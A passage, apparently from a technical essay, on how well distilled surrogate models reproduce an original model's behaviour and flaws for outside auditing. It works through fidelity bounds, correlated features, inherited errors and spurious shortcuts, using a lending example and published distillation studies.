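They also tested which images to use for distillation by training a teacher on half of CIFAR-100 and distilling it with that half, the other half, or both. Students that saw only the other half matched the teacher more closely than those that saw only its training half, but were less accurate. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely have the original's training data. Using both halves worked best, but agreement still reached only about 85%.

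Stanton and colleagues attribute the imperfect agreement to optimisation, the process of adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The students did not fully match the teacher even on the images they were trained to match. With 50,000 synthetic photographs, agreement on the training images was 95%. With a heavy mixture of rotations, flips and colour changes, it fell to 60% for a single teacher, but that mixture gave better test agreement than some that were easier to fit. More varied inputs contain more information about the teacher but are harder to fit.

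They then tried to fix the optimisation in a smaller network. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Switching to another common training algorithm made things worse. They succeeded by starting the student close to the teacher, setting its initial weights to a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still ended at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

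This is strong evidence that a good copy existed and that ordinary training could not find it from a random start. An outside auditor cannot use this trick. A linear surrogate avoids the problem because least squares easily finds the best fit, but that fit may still be poor if the original is not linear.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* extended the test by giving students up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had trained on, using a synthetic version of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Agreement on training images and agreement on test images converged, and the gap between them shrank roughly inversely with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data roughly halved it. They converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. The training settings were not ideal, so the exact value may not mean much.

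An auditor could decide whether to buy more queries by comparing how often her surrogate agrees with the original on the queries it trained on and on new ones. If it agrees on 92% of the training queries and 84% of the new ones, more queries will probably help. If both figures are 85%, she should try a different kind of surrogate or a better training method instead.

She should also try several temperatures. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, higher temperatures made students more accurate but less faithful on the training images, while Stanton and colleagues got better test agreement at a temperature of 4 than at 1. The two papers also differ on whether fidelity rises with accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that when students had less data than their teachers, the students that gained most in fidelity from distillation also gained most in accuracy. This is compatible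 with the CIFAR-100 result, because a student with little data has a lot to learn from its teacher before it can outperform it.

### What 97% agreement guarantees

Suppose the surrogate and the original disagree on a share $e$ of inputs, and a subgroup makes up a share $p$ of those inputs. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall inside the subgroup. The share of the subgroup on which the models disagree is therefore at most

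$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{e}{p}\right)$$

If the surrogate and the original agree on 97% of applicants, they disagree on 3%. If 5% of applicants live in one postcode, the models may disagree on up to $0.03/0.05$, or 60%, of the applicants there. If only 2% live there, the models may disagree on all of them. High overall agreement therefore guarantees very little about small groups, and flaws often affect small groups.

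The worst case is unlikely, but errors do cluster. Burger trained a neural network on a two-dimensional problem and fitted 50 local surrogates, each imitating the network around a different point on the boundary between its two classes. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the point each surrogate was meant to explain. Relative to a constant guess, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near the point. The inner region contained about 4% of the sampled inputs, so it had little effect on the overall score.

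The same bound shows that the surrogate must reproduce part of any large enough flaw. Suppose a flaw makes the original decline a share $q$ of all applicants. The surrogate can disagree with the original on at most a share $e$ of all applicants, so it must also decline at least $1-e/q$ of the affected group. If the flaw affects 10% of applicants and agreement is 97%, the surrogate declines at least 70% of those affected. At the same agreement, the surrogate may not reproduce any of a flaw that affects 3% of applicants or fewer. Even when the surrogate declines the same people, it may do so because of a different feature.

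A high R-squared can hide a flaw in a similar way. Suppose a postcode that covers 5% of applicants adds 0.54 to their log-odds, which raises a 12% risk to 19%. If postcode is unrelated to the other features and the original's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the postcode effect accounts for $0.05\times0.95\times0.54^2$, or about 1.4%, of the variance. A surrogate that ignored postcode but copied everything else perfectly would miss the flaw completely and still have an R-squared of about 0.986, which most people would call an excellent fit.

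The simplest solution is to measure fidelity within each group that matters. If the models agree on 100 randomly chosen applicants from the postcode, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 3% of all applicants there. This bound is much tighter than the 60% one and takes only 100 queries. But the method only works for groups she thinks to check.

### What happens when the audit uses different inputs

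Auditors often measure fidelity on one set of inputs and look for flaws on another. They might use past applications for the first and invented ones for the second. Let $Q(x)$ be how common an input is in the fidelity sample and $P(x)$ how common it is in the audit. If no input is more than $w$ times as common in the audit, then $P(x)\le wQ(x)$. Let $d(x)$ be 1 where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere. Then

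$$\sum_x P(x)d(x)\;\le\; w\sum_x Q(x)d(x)\;=\;we$$

Suppose people with short credit histories make up 4% of past applicants but 20% of the auditor's tests, and the mix of applicants within that group and within the rest stays the same. People with short histories are then five times as common in the tests, so $w$ is 5. If the models agree on 97% of past applications, they may disagree on up to 5 × 3% = 15% of the tests. The subgroup bound is a special case, since testing only a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of past applicants makes its members $1/p$ times as common.

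If the audit includes inputs that never occur in the fidelity sample, no value of $w$ works, so there is no bound. The models could disagree on every new kind of application even if they agreed on every past one.

A test of reliance on postcode changes only the postcode on a real application, which may produce a combination of postcode, income and house price that no past applicant had. Fidelity on past applications then does not show whether the surrogate responds to the change as the original would. Errors can also add up, because reliance is a difference between two predictions. If the surrogate is off by three percentage points on average for each version of the application, its estimates of reliance may be off by as much as six on average, nearly the whole of a seven-point postcode effect.

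Measuring fidelity on invented inputs is also risky. Burger added random noise to records from a census data set and checked whether the new records obeyed basic rules, such as that capital gains cannot be negative and nobody works more than 168 hours a week. About 73% broke at least one rule. Preserving the correlations between the features did not help. A surrogate could match the original very closely on such records and still differ from it on records of real people.

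### When two features always coincide

Correlated features mislead a surrogate most when they always coincide. Suppose the original starts from a 12% risk of default and adds seven points if the applicant has a low income. It ignores postcode. In the auditor's queries, everyone with a low income lives in a district called Northside, and nobody else does. A surrogate that adds seven points for Northside and ignores income gives exactly the same answers:

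| Income | District | In the queries? | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Northside | Yes | 19% | 19% |
| Not low | Elsewhere | Yes | 12% | 12% |
| Low | Elsewhere | No | 19% | 12% |
| Not low | Northside | No | 12% | 19% |

On the queries, agreement is 100%, the KL divergence is zero and R-squared is 1. Holding back some of the queries for testing doesn't help, because the two features coincide there too. The surrogate has the form

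$$\hat S = 12 + a\cdot[\text{low income}] + b\cdot[\text{Northside}]$$

and any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 7 fit perfectly. The training method determines which ones the auditor sees. A decision tree would split on one of the features arbitrarily. A method that penalises large squared coefficients would settle on 3.5 for each, and the auditor might report that the lender uses both. If she reports that it penalises Northside, this is a false alarm.

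She can find out how the original uses income and postcode by submitting two more applications, keeping everything else the same. The first has a low income and a postcode outside Northside, and the second has a higher income and a Northside postcode. If the original returns 19% for the first and 12% for the second, it uses income. If it returns 12% for the first and 19% for the second, it uses postcode. If it returns 15.5% for both, it gives the two features equal weight, and if it returns 12% for both, it adds the seven points only when low income and a Northside postcode occur together. She could not have learned this from thousands more queries in which the two always occurred together.

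Features rarely coincide perfectly in real data, but near-coincidence causes almost as much trouble. If income and district imply different decisions for only 2% of applicants, a surrogate that uses the wrong feature still agrees with the original on at least 98%. The evidence of which feature the original uses is in the other 2%, and it could easily be lost if a neural surrogate disagrees with the original on 10% of applicants for other reasons. The auditor can make the two features conflict in half the queries by setting each one independently with even odds. Starting from real applications and changing one field at a time limits the number of impossible applicants.

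Burger found a similar effect with surrogates of a model trained on the census data. Across 250 cases, changing how the method sampled its inputs changed the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well they predicted the model's outputs. An auditor who has only past records, as in the COMPAS audits, cannot submit the separating queries. She can instead look for exceptions in those records, such as the few low-income applicants who live outside Northside. If there are none, she should report that she cannot distinguish the two features with the data.

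A dishonest explainer could choose an explanation that approximates a model closely but misleads people about it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) studies misleading explanations of untrustworthy models and defines fidelity as one minus the explanation's relative error. Under that definition, a misleading explanation has high fidelity if its error is low on the chosen inputs.

### Models that match on familiar inputs and differ on new ones

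Experiments on small language models show that this happens without contrived data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified part of each model, for example by compressing the internal numbers that determine which earlier bracket it attends to. They built these simplified models from the original's own weights instead of distilling them, which should, if anything, have made them better copies.

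Compressing those numbers to only four dimensions produced a simplified model that gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the simplified model often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. An auditor who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises and raised a false alarm.

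Another simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend to a single earlier bracket instead of several, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements of brackets but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. An auditor who relied on it could miss some of the original's failures. So a surrogate that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may not match it on another.

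Friedman and colleagues repeated the compression test on models that predict the next character of computer code. The models had learned from Java functions, and the simplified versions were less faithful to them on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was largest for tasks that need a precise rule, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Compressing one part of the model reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no clear loss of fidelity, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The compression may have failed because it kept only what mattered on the familiar data, and the researchers suggest that including unfamiliar data might reduce some of the failures.

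*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a natural version of the income-and-postcode problem. Li and colleagues trained 270 models to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit every training example. Under the first, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to nest, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The string "(())" passes both rules, and "(()" fails both. Li and colleagues held back strings that pass only the first rule, such as "))((", for testing.

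All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so any two of them agreed on at least 98%. On the new strings, they behaved very differently:

- 66 models called every one of them true, as the counting rule requires.
- 28 called at least 90% of them false, in line with the nesting rule, but only three did so for all of them.
- 18 simply looked at whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have relied on this for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

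The rest fell in between. If the original follows the nesting rule and the surrogate follows the counting rule, they agree on almost all familiar strings and on none of the new ones. These models learned from true labels rather than from a teacher. Soft labels might have helped separate the rules, though probably not much if the teacher was nearly certain about every familiar string.

Li and colleagues compared models that had the same design but different random starting weights or a different order of training examples. Changing either one often altered accuracy on the new strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

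An auditor can train several surrogates from different random starts and look for inputs on which they give different yes-or-no answers. At least one surrogate must disagree with the original on each of these inputs, so they are good candidates for further queries. Agreement among surrogates is less informative. Every one-layer model that Li and colleagues trained with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, learned the counting rule. If an auditor had used only that design and the original followed the nesting rule, her surrogates would all have agreed with each other and been wrong about the original.

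## Does a student inherit its teacher's mistakes and weaknesses?

An auditor who finds a mistake in a surrogate wants to know whether it came from the original model. Even if both models make the mistake, distillation may not be the cause. They may both get a case wrong because it is hard or because they learned from similar data. A student has inherited its teacher's mistakes only if its mistakes match the teacher's more closely than do those of a comparable student trained without that teacher.

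### Why resemblance needs a control

Models trained separately on the same task share many errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared image classifiers with no distillation between them. Each was right on about 60.5% of the test photographs in TinyImageNet, which covers 200 kinds of object, but two of them gave the same answer on 84.7%. They cannot both have been right on more than 60.5%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 24%. Each model therefore shared at least 61% of its errors with the other.

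Those two models started from the same random weights, which probably increased the overlap. But the overlap was also large in the jet-tagging study by Agarwal and colleagues, where most students differed from their teachers in both design and size. The study's counts imply that even students trained without a teacher repeated roughly 60% to 80% of each teacher's false positives.

Soft labels can also improve a student for reasons unrelated to its teacher. Because they rarely assign all the probability to one class, they regularise the student, meaning they stop it from fitting its training data too closely. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. These targets contain no information about any teacher, yet they often produced the most accurate students. In one TinyImageNet experiment, the best student trained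 this way reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled student and 64.0% for a student trained on true labels alone. So a student's improvement after distillation is poor evidence that it has learned anything specific to its teacher.

The usual control is an independent student, which has the distilled student's architecture but no teacher. Inheritance is then a difference between two rates:

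$$P(\text{distilled student has the flaw}\mid\text{teacher has it})-P(\text{independent student has it}\mid\text{teacher has it})$$

Tan and colleagues fitted an outcome model alongside each surrogate. They used it for a different purpose, but it can serve as this control in a lending audit.

### Images that fool the teacher

Ojha and colleagues used this control to study adversarial images, which are photographs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They used the teacher's gradient to alter 5,000 ImageNet photographs in five small steps. About 85% of these fooled the teacher, and they tested the students only on those.

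They distilled each teacher in three ways. One matched its output probabilities, and the other two matched its internal features. An outside auditor can only match outputs, so that column matters most to her:

| Teacher and student | Independent student fooled | Distilled on outputs | Distilled on internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3%, 50.5% |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8%, 70.5% |
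| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7%, 49.0% |
| ViT to ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3%, 23.5% |
| VGG19 to VGG11, with images made to fool an unrelated network | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7%, 70.6% |

In the first three rows, the teacher's adversarial images fooled every distilled student more often than the independent one. This is not because distillation makes students easier to fool in general, since images made for an unrelated network (last row) fooled the distilled and independent students at rates less than two percentage points apart. The effect also doesn't depend on greater accuracy, because the teacher's images still fooled distilled students more when Ojha and colleagues selected ones that were no more accurate than the independent student.

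There was no clear effect when the teacher was ViT, a transformer that compares patches from all over an image, and the student was a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. Ojha and colleagues suspect that the two designs are too different for current distillation methods to handle. An auditor often doesn't know the original's architecture, so she should probably try more than one kind of surrogate.

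The effect is real but modest. With the ResNet50 teacher, distilling on outputs raised the rate to about 52%, from 44% without distillation, and each figure is an average of only two training runs.

### How can a student copy responses it never saw?

A student can also inherit how its teacher responds to changes in the input. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The teacher then gave the same answer to a photograph and a recoloured version 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained independently of the teacher. A student distilled on the teacher's outputs reached 82.1%, although it was not trained on any recoloured photographs.

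Most of this increase came from the particular teacher. Distilling from a teacher without the colour training raised the rate only to 74.0%. Soft labels made from the true label and random noise also had little effect. A transformer teacher again passed on much less. With colour changes of strength 0.3, its student's rate rose from 60.8% to 62.5%, compared with 75.3% for the convolutional teacher's student.

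Ojha and colleagues explain these results through the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a model switches from one answer to another. Take a linear classifier with $m$ features that answers yes when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive. An independent student learns from labels $y_i$, each equal to 1 or −1, and only has to put every example on the correct side:

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)>0$$

Many different boundaries do this. A student distilled on the teacher's raw scores has to match a number for each example:

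$$w_s\cdot x_i+b_s=w_t\cdot x_i+b_t$$

There are $m+1$ unknowns, so $m+1$ examples are enough if their features vary independently. The only solution is then the teacher's own weights, so the student copies the teacher's boundary everywhere, including wherever that boundary is wrong. For a linear lending model with two features, an auditor could recover the whole model from three such examples with scores, but three decisions would leave infinitely many possibilities. In the income-and-Northside example, the features did not vary independently, so the auditor could not determine which one the lender used, even from exact scores.

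*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, reaches a similar result for students that learn only part of the problem. The student inherits the teacher's error one for one within the part it learns. This suggests that a surrogate can copy some of the original's errors exactly and miss others because it never learned the relevant features.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, so Ojha and colleagues measured how closely the student's decision boundaries matched the teacher's. They trained a teacher on plain grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits on patches of photographs. The students saw only the grey digits. Distillation on outputs raised the similarity score, where 1 means identical, from 0.91 to 0.93 for grey digits and from 0.42 to 0.67 for coloured ones. The student had apparently learned something about how the teacher handles colour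 from grey digits alone, though a score of 0.67 is still far from a copy.

Their results on photographs show the same pattern. Distilling VGG19's outputs into ResNet18 raised agreement only from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary photographs, but from 21.7% to 28.8% on photographs with altered style. An auditor who compares her surrogate with an independent student only on familiar inputs may therefore underestimate what the surrogate has inherited.

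### A teacher that works poorly for one group

Ojha and colleagues also tested whether a student inherits unfairness. They trained networks to classify gender from photographs of people from seven racial groups. They trained the teacher on 4,000 faces from each of six groups and none from the seventh, which they call Race 3. The students' training set had 3,850 faces, more than half of them from Race 3. They chose this mixture because a student trained on it alone performed about equally well for every group.

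The teacher was more accurate overall than the independent student but did relatively poorly on Race 3. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but improved it less on Race 3 than on the other groups. This made the student's accuracy unequal across groups, although its own data did not cause the disparity.

This example is useful to an auditor because the surrogate showed a weakness that came from gaps in the teacher's data, which the auditor would never see. But the evidence is weaker than for adversarial images. Accuracy on Race 3 still rose, and there was no comparison with a teacher trained on all seven groups, which would have shown whether distillation alone produces uneven gains.

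### More agreement on errors than on correct answers

Mason-Williams and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes on a much larger scale. The 2026 version of their paper covers 4,189 models trained on images, sounds and text. In most of the experiments, the student had the same architecture and starting weights as its teacher, so an exact copy was possible. They compared each distilled student with two controls: an independent student that saw the training examples in a different order from the teacher, and a student that learned from the equal probabilities described above. They counted transfer only when most of their similarity measures improved significantly over both controls.

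They then split the test inputs into those the teacher got right and those it got wrong. Let $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ be the share of each on which another model gives the teacher's answer. For a student $S$, a control $B$ and a teacher $M$, the gains from distillation are

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}}=A_{\text{correct}}(S,M)-A_{\text{correct}}(B,M)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}=A_{\text{incorrect}}(S,M)-A_{\text{incorrect}}(B,M)$$

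Transfer is asymmetric towards errors when $\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}>\Delta_{\text{correct}}$. On an error, agreement means giving the same wrong answer, not merely being wrong as well.

Many experiments found little transfer of any kind. When transfer was more than marginal, it was usually greater for the teacher's errors than for its correct answers. One of the largest effects was in a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's text. Its students gained up to 10 percentage points of agreement on the teacher's errors and just over 2 on its correct answers.

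On TinyImageNet, teachers that were more accurate on new photographs passed on far more of their mistakes. The first set of teachers had almost memorised their training photographs, with 99.98% accuracy on them but only about 61% on new ones. Their students gained about 0.2 percentage points of agreement on the teacher's errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained new teachers on randomly altered photographs. These teachers got only 84% of their training photographs right but about 64% of new ones, and their students gained about 12 points of agreement on errors.

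Part of the asymmetry may arise just because agreement on errors has more room to improve. Suppose a control already agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 40% of its errors. A student that removes a fifth of the remaining disagreement in each group gains 1 percentage point on correct answers and 12 on errors, without any special tendency to learn errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues write that students preferentially use their capacity to match the teacher's errors, which seems to be a stronger claim than the formula can support. This distinction matters less to an auditor, who benefits from extra agreement on errors whatever causes it.

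The asymmetry also explains how studies of overall agreement can find so little transfer. If the teacher's accuracy is $a$, the gain in overall agreement is

$$a\,\Delta_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}$$

If a teacher is right 95% of the time and a student's agreement with it rises by 0.2 points on its correct answers and 10 points on its errors, overall agreement increases by only 0.7 points, which researchers could easily dismiss as noise. This fits the finding by Stanton and colleagues that students of other teachers often matched a teacher nearly as well as its own students did. A student could learn most of the teacher's correct answers from the true labels, so agreement on the teacher's errors is the clearest evidence of which teacher it had.

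### A planted spelling mistake

To see whether a student would copy one specific error, Mason-Williams and colleagues planted a flaw in the Shakespeare model. They replaced every "the" in the teacher's training text with "tha". They then gave teachers and students prompts from the unaltered text that ended in "th" and counted how often each model continued with "a" or "e". Averaged over ten students of one teacher, the counts were:

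| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the planted flaw | 454 | 285 |
| Independent student | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, 10% weight on the teacher | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, 50% weight on the teacher | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, 90% weight on the teacher | 436 | 344 |
| Equal probabilities, 90% weight | 127 | 826 |

The independent student's "tha" completions presumably include ordinary words such as "that". With 90% of the weight on the teacher, the student's count was about 95% of the way from the independent student's to the teacher's. Students of two other teachers with the same flaw gave similar results. This is strong evidence of inheritance, because the researchers caused the error themselves and equal probabilities did not reproduce it.

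With 50% of the weight on the teacher, the student covered only about 27% of the distance, and with 10% it covered none. An auditor studying the 10% student would have missed the flaw, even though that student learned from the flawed model.

### Why errors pass in some settings and not others

The slope of the training loss explains much of this pattern. At a temperature of 1, the slope with respect to the student's logit for class $k$ is

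$$(1-\alpha)(p_{s,k}-y_k)+\alpha(p_{s,k}-p_{t,k})$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher, $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. For a wrong class this simplifies to $p_{s,k}-\alpha p_{t,k}$. Training therefore raises the student's probability for a wrong class whenever it is below $\alpha p_{t,k}$. Mason-Williams and colleagues offer this as a mechanism consistent with their results, not as proof that students always inherit errors.

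If the student could fit each case separately, the slope would reach zero at

$$p_s=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,p_t$$

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 70% risk of default for someone who repaid. The student's target is 63% if $\alpha$ is 0.9, 35% if it is 0.5 and 7% if it is 0.1. With a cut-off of 50%, only the student with $\alpha=0.9$ would make the same mistake. This agrees with the earlier advice that an auditor should leave out the true labels by setting $\alpha$ to 1.

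The formula also explains the TinyImageNet contrast. A teacher that has memorised its training photographs assigns nearly 100% probability to the true class on each one. Its soft labels are almost the same as the true labels, so they contain little evidence of the mistakes it makes on new photographs. For the same reason, an auditor should prefer to query the original on cases that were probably not in its training data. Old loan applications that the lender used for training may reveal little, however many she has.

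A student's size also affects how much it inherits. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the width of a Shakespeare student from 10% to 100% of its teacher's. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the gain in agreement grew about 2.4 times on correct answers and more than five times on errors. A small surrogate is easier to study but may lack many of the original's mistakes.

Raising the temperature reduced transfer without removing the asymmetry. In a half-width Shakespeare student, the largest gain on errors fell from 6.3 percentage points at temperature 1 to 3.8 at temperature 2 and 2.2 at temperature 4. The gain on correct answers fell from 1.9 to 0.9 to 0.1 over the same temperatures. This seems to conflict with Stanton and colleagues, who got better agreement at temperature 4 than at 1, possibly because Mason-Williams and colleagues print their loss without the factor $T^2$, although they mention it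 elsewhere. If they also left it out of their code, raising the temperature would have reduced the weight on the teacher as well. An auditor should include the factor.

The way the student collects its training examples can also keep it from inheriting an error. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, so the student may never produce the mistake and therefore not learn it. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with Qwen3 students. When a student already made an error in at least 0.11% of its samples, its error rate always rose to at least half the teacher's within 42 training steps, but a student that started without the error did not acquire it. The threshold varied between models. A student could also acquire an error indirectly, as when correcting its habit of running past the end of a list taught it the teacher's mistake of ending the list too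 early.

### From the student's mistakes back to the teacher's

These experiments mostly measure what fraction of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats. An auditor who finds mistakes in the student needs to know what fraction of them the teacher also makes. The two rates can be very different, because a student might repeat nearly all of its teacher's mistakes and still make so many of its own that most of the auditor's findings are false alarms.

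The student's error on any case has two parts. If $y$ is the truth, $t$ the teacher's prediction and $s$ the student's, then

$$y-s=(y-t)+(t-s)$$

The term $y-t$ is the teacher's error, and $t-s$ is the student's error in copying the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) notes that if the student copies the teacher perfectly, only the teacher's error remains. Otherwise, the auditor sees the sum of the two errors and cannot tell from the surrogate alone which one is responsible.

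The jet-tagging study lets us calculate both rates. Agarwal and colleagues set every model to accept half of the real top-quark jets, then counted how many other jets it wrongly accepted. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, students were more likely to make the mistake if their own teacher had made it, so general improvement at the task does not fully explain the repeated mistakes.

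One combination used a small transformer as the student and a pretrained model called ParT as the teacher. The average counts over three runs were:

| Student | False positives shared with the teacher | Other false positives | Share that the teacher also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a teacher | 211 | 303 | 41% |
| Distilled | 235 | 100 | 70% |

Across all 30 combinations, the teacher also made 61% to 86% of a distilled student's false positives, compared with 41% to 70% for undistilled students. Distillation raised this share mostly by removing false positives that the teacher did not make. In the example, it removed 203 of these and added 24 that the teacher shared. An auditor who tested the distilled student's false positives on the teacher would confirm about seven in ten, compared with four in ten for an undistilled student.

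Even four in ten is high, since this teacher wrongly accepted only about one jet in 644. Any good model trained on the same task would therefore provide much of the surrogate's value as a guide to the original's mistakes. The surrogate is less good at finding all of those mistakes. Of the teacher's roughly 314 false positives, the distilled student missed about a quarter and the undistilled one missed about a third.

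These rates may not apply to a lender. Agarwal and colleagues gave the true labels 30% of the weight in training, and they counted individual jets, not a pattern such as a penalty for one postcode. The results of Ojha and colleagues don't show whether an attack built on a surrogate would fool the original, because their images started from the teacher.

An independent student, trained only on real defaults, can still help an auditor decide what to test first. If her surrogate penalises a postcode and the independent student does not, the penalty may well come from the original. If both penalise it, the cause could be the data or the kind of model she chose, so the surrogate's penalty is weaker evidence about the original. But she shouldn't subtract one effect from the other to estimate the flaw. If the surrogate adds seven points of risk and the independent student adds six, the original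 may still add all seven. She should test that postcode too, because applicants bear the whole penalty even if other models would have imposed most of it.

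## Does a student pick up its teacher's reliance on a spurious feature?

A student may rely on a spurious feature because it copied the teacher's reliance, or because the feature happens to predict the answer in the student's own training data. When a surrogate penalises a postcode, the auditor learns something about the original only if the surrogate copied the penalty from it.

Abbasi tried to separate the two using classifiers of encrypted internet traffic. These models cannot read what a connection carries, so they identify which of 102 web services it belongs to from the timing, direction and size of its first 30 packets, plus some summary statistics. The data cover a year of traffic on the Czech national research network. Abbasi fixed ten hypotheses and the method of analysis before computing any test results, which left little room to select favorable ones. The results supported two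 of the ten hypotheses.

### A planted feature and a flip test

Abbasi planted a shortcut by adding one input with eight possible values. Each service has a number, and the "correct" value is the remainder when that number is divided by eight. During training, the input took the correct value with probability $\rho$ and a random value otherwise. A random value is correct one time in eight, so at $\rho=0.9$ the input was correct for about 91% of connections. The correct value narrows the 102 candidate services to 12 or 13.

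The flip test measures how much a trained model relies on this feature. Abbasi ran each model twice on the same connections, changing only the planted feature:

$$\text{reliance}=F(\text{feature correct})-F(\text{feature wrong})$$

$F$ is macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives every service equal weight, however rare. A model that ignores the feature scores the same both times, so its reliance is zero. The test only detects changes in the top answer, so it misses cases where the feature changes only a model's confidence.

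The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the students about 101,000. The distilled students trained at a temperature of 4, with 90% of the weight on the teacher. The averages over three runs were:

| Model | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.800 |
| Independent student | 0 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.945 |
| Distilled student | 0 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.870 |

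At $\rho=0.9$, the distilled student relied on the feature almost twice as much as its teacher did. An auditor using this surrogate would correctly conclude that the original uses the feature, but would overestimate its effect. The independent student, which had no contact with the teacher, gave nearly the same figure, so the surrogate's reliance came mostly from the training data.

Abbasi predicted that distillation would increase reliance, but it did not. At $\rho=1$, the distilled student's reliance was about halfway between the independent student's and the teacher's, so the soft labels may have reduced it there. I would not conclude much from one comparison of three runs.

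### Small surrogates can exaggerate a shortcut

Below $\rho=1$, both kinds of small student relied on the feature about twice as much as the teacher, regardless of how they were trained. Abbasi attributes the difference to model size, because a large model can extract more evidence from the packets themselves and so relies less on the shortcut.

The same thing can happen in the lending example. Suppose the original adds 3 points of risk for living in Northside and 10 points for a complicated pattern in someone's credit history. The surrogate is too simple to represent that pattern. If 60% of applicants in Northside have it and 20% of those elsewhere do, the best the surrogate can do is to add

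$$3+10\times(0.6-0.2)=7$$

points for Northside. Its average prediction for each district is right, but it reports more than twice the original's reliance on postcode.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found a similar pattern with known shortcuts in language and image data sets. Students' performance generally dropped more than their teachers' between ordinary test cases and cases where the shortcut fails, and the smallest students' performance dropped the most. Using a larger teacher did not reliably help. Students trained without a teacher did about as well as distilled ones on the cases where the shortcut fails, which also suggests that size matters more than distillation.

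Abbasi's study gives only weak evidence that the student's size matters, because its shortcut experiment used only one size of student. The teacher also had a different design from the student and trained for half as many passes through the data. An auditor can check for an effect of size by fitting surrogates of several sizes. If reliance on postcode keeps falling as the surrogates grow, the small ones probably rely on it more than the original model does.

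### What passes when the student never receives the feature

In another condition, Abbasi gave the planted feature to the teacher but not to the student, so the student's reliance on it was zero by construction. The open question was whether the teacher's shortcut would affect the student in some other way, through the soft labels.

Training the teacher at $\rho=0.9$ or $1$ made the student over-confident. Abbasi measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The error was 0.0086 higher for these students than for students of teachers trained at $\rho=0$. This was one of the two hypotheses that the results supported. The students also became slightly better at recognising services that were not in their training data, although Abbasi had expected them to become worse. Their accuracy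 on known services did not change.

An increase of less than one percentage point would be almost useless as a warning sign, because models become over-confident for many reasons and the auditor has no shortcut-free version of the original to compare with. If postcode is missing from her records, she will either miss the original's reliance on it or see that reliance in distorted form, through a correlated feature such as income.

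### The teacher-swap control

The other supported hypothesis was that a student's scores follow those of its own teacher. Comparing the student with an independent one is not quite enough to show this, because soft labels change a student even when they contain nothing specific to a teacher. Abbasi therefore distilled the same student from two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, an ensemble of five networks (teacher A) and a single wider network (teacher B).

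For every connection, each model produces an energy score, $\log\sum_i\exp(z_i)$, where $z_i$ are its logits. A high score suggests that the connection belongs to a service the model knows. Let $r$ be the correlation between two models' rankings of the connections by this score. For a student $S_A$ distilled from A and an independent student $D$, the shift towards A is

$$[r(S_A,A)-r(S_A,B)]-[r(D,A)-r(D,B)]$$

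The second bracket is needed because the independent student already resembled A (correlation 0.749) more than B (0.707). Averaging five networks gives more typical scores, so any student would tend to resemble the ensemble.

| How the student trained | Shift towards its own teacher |
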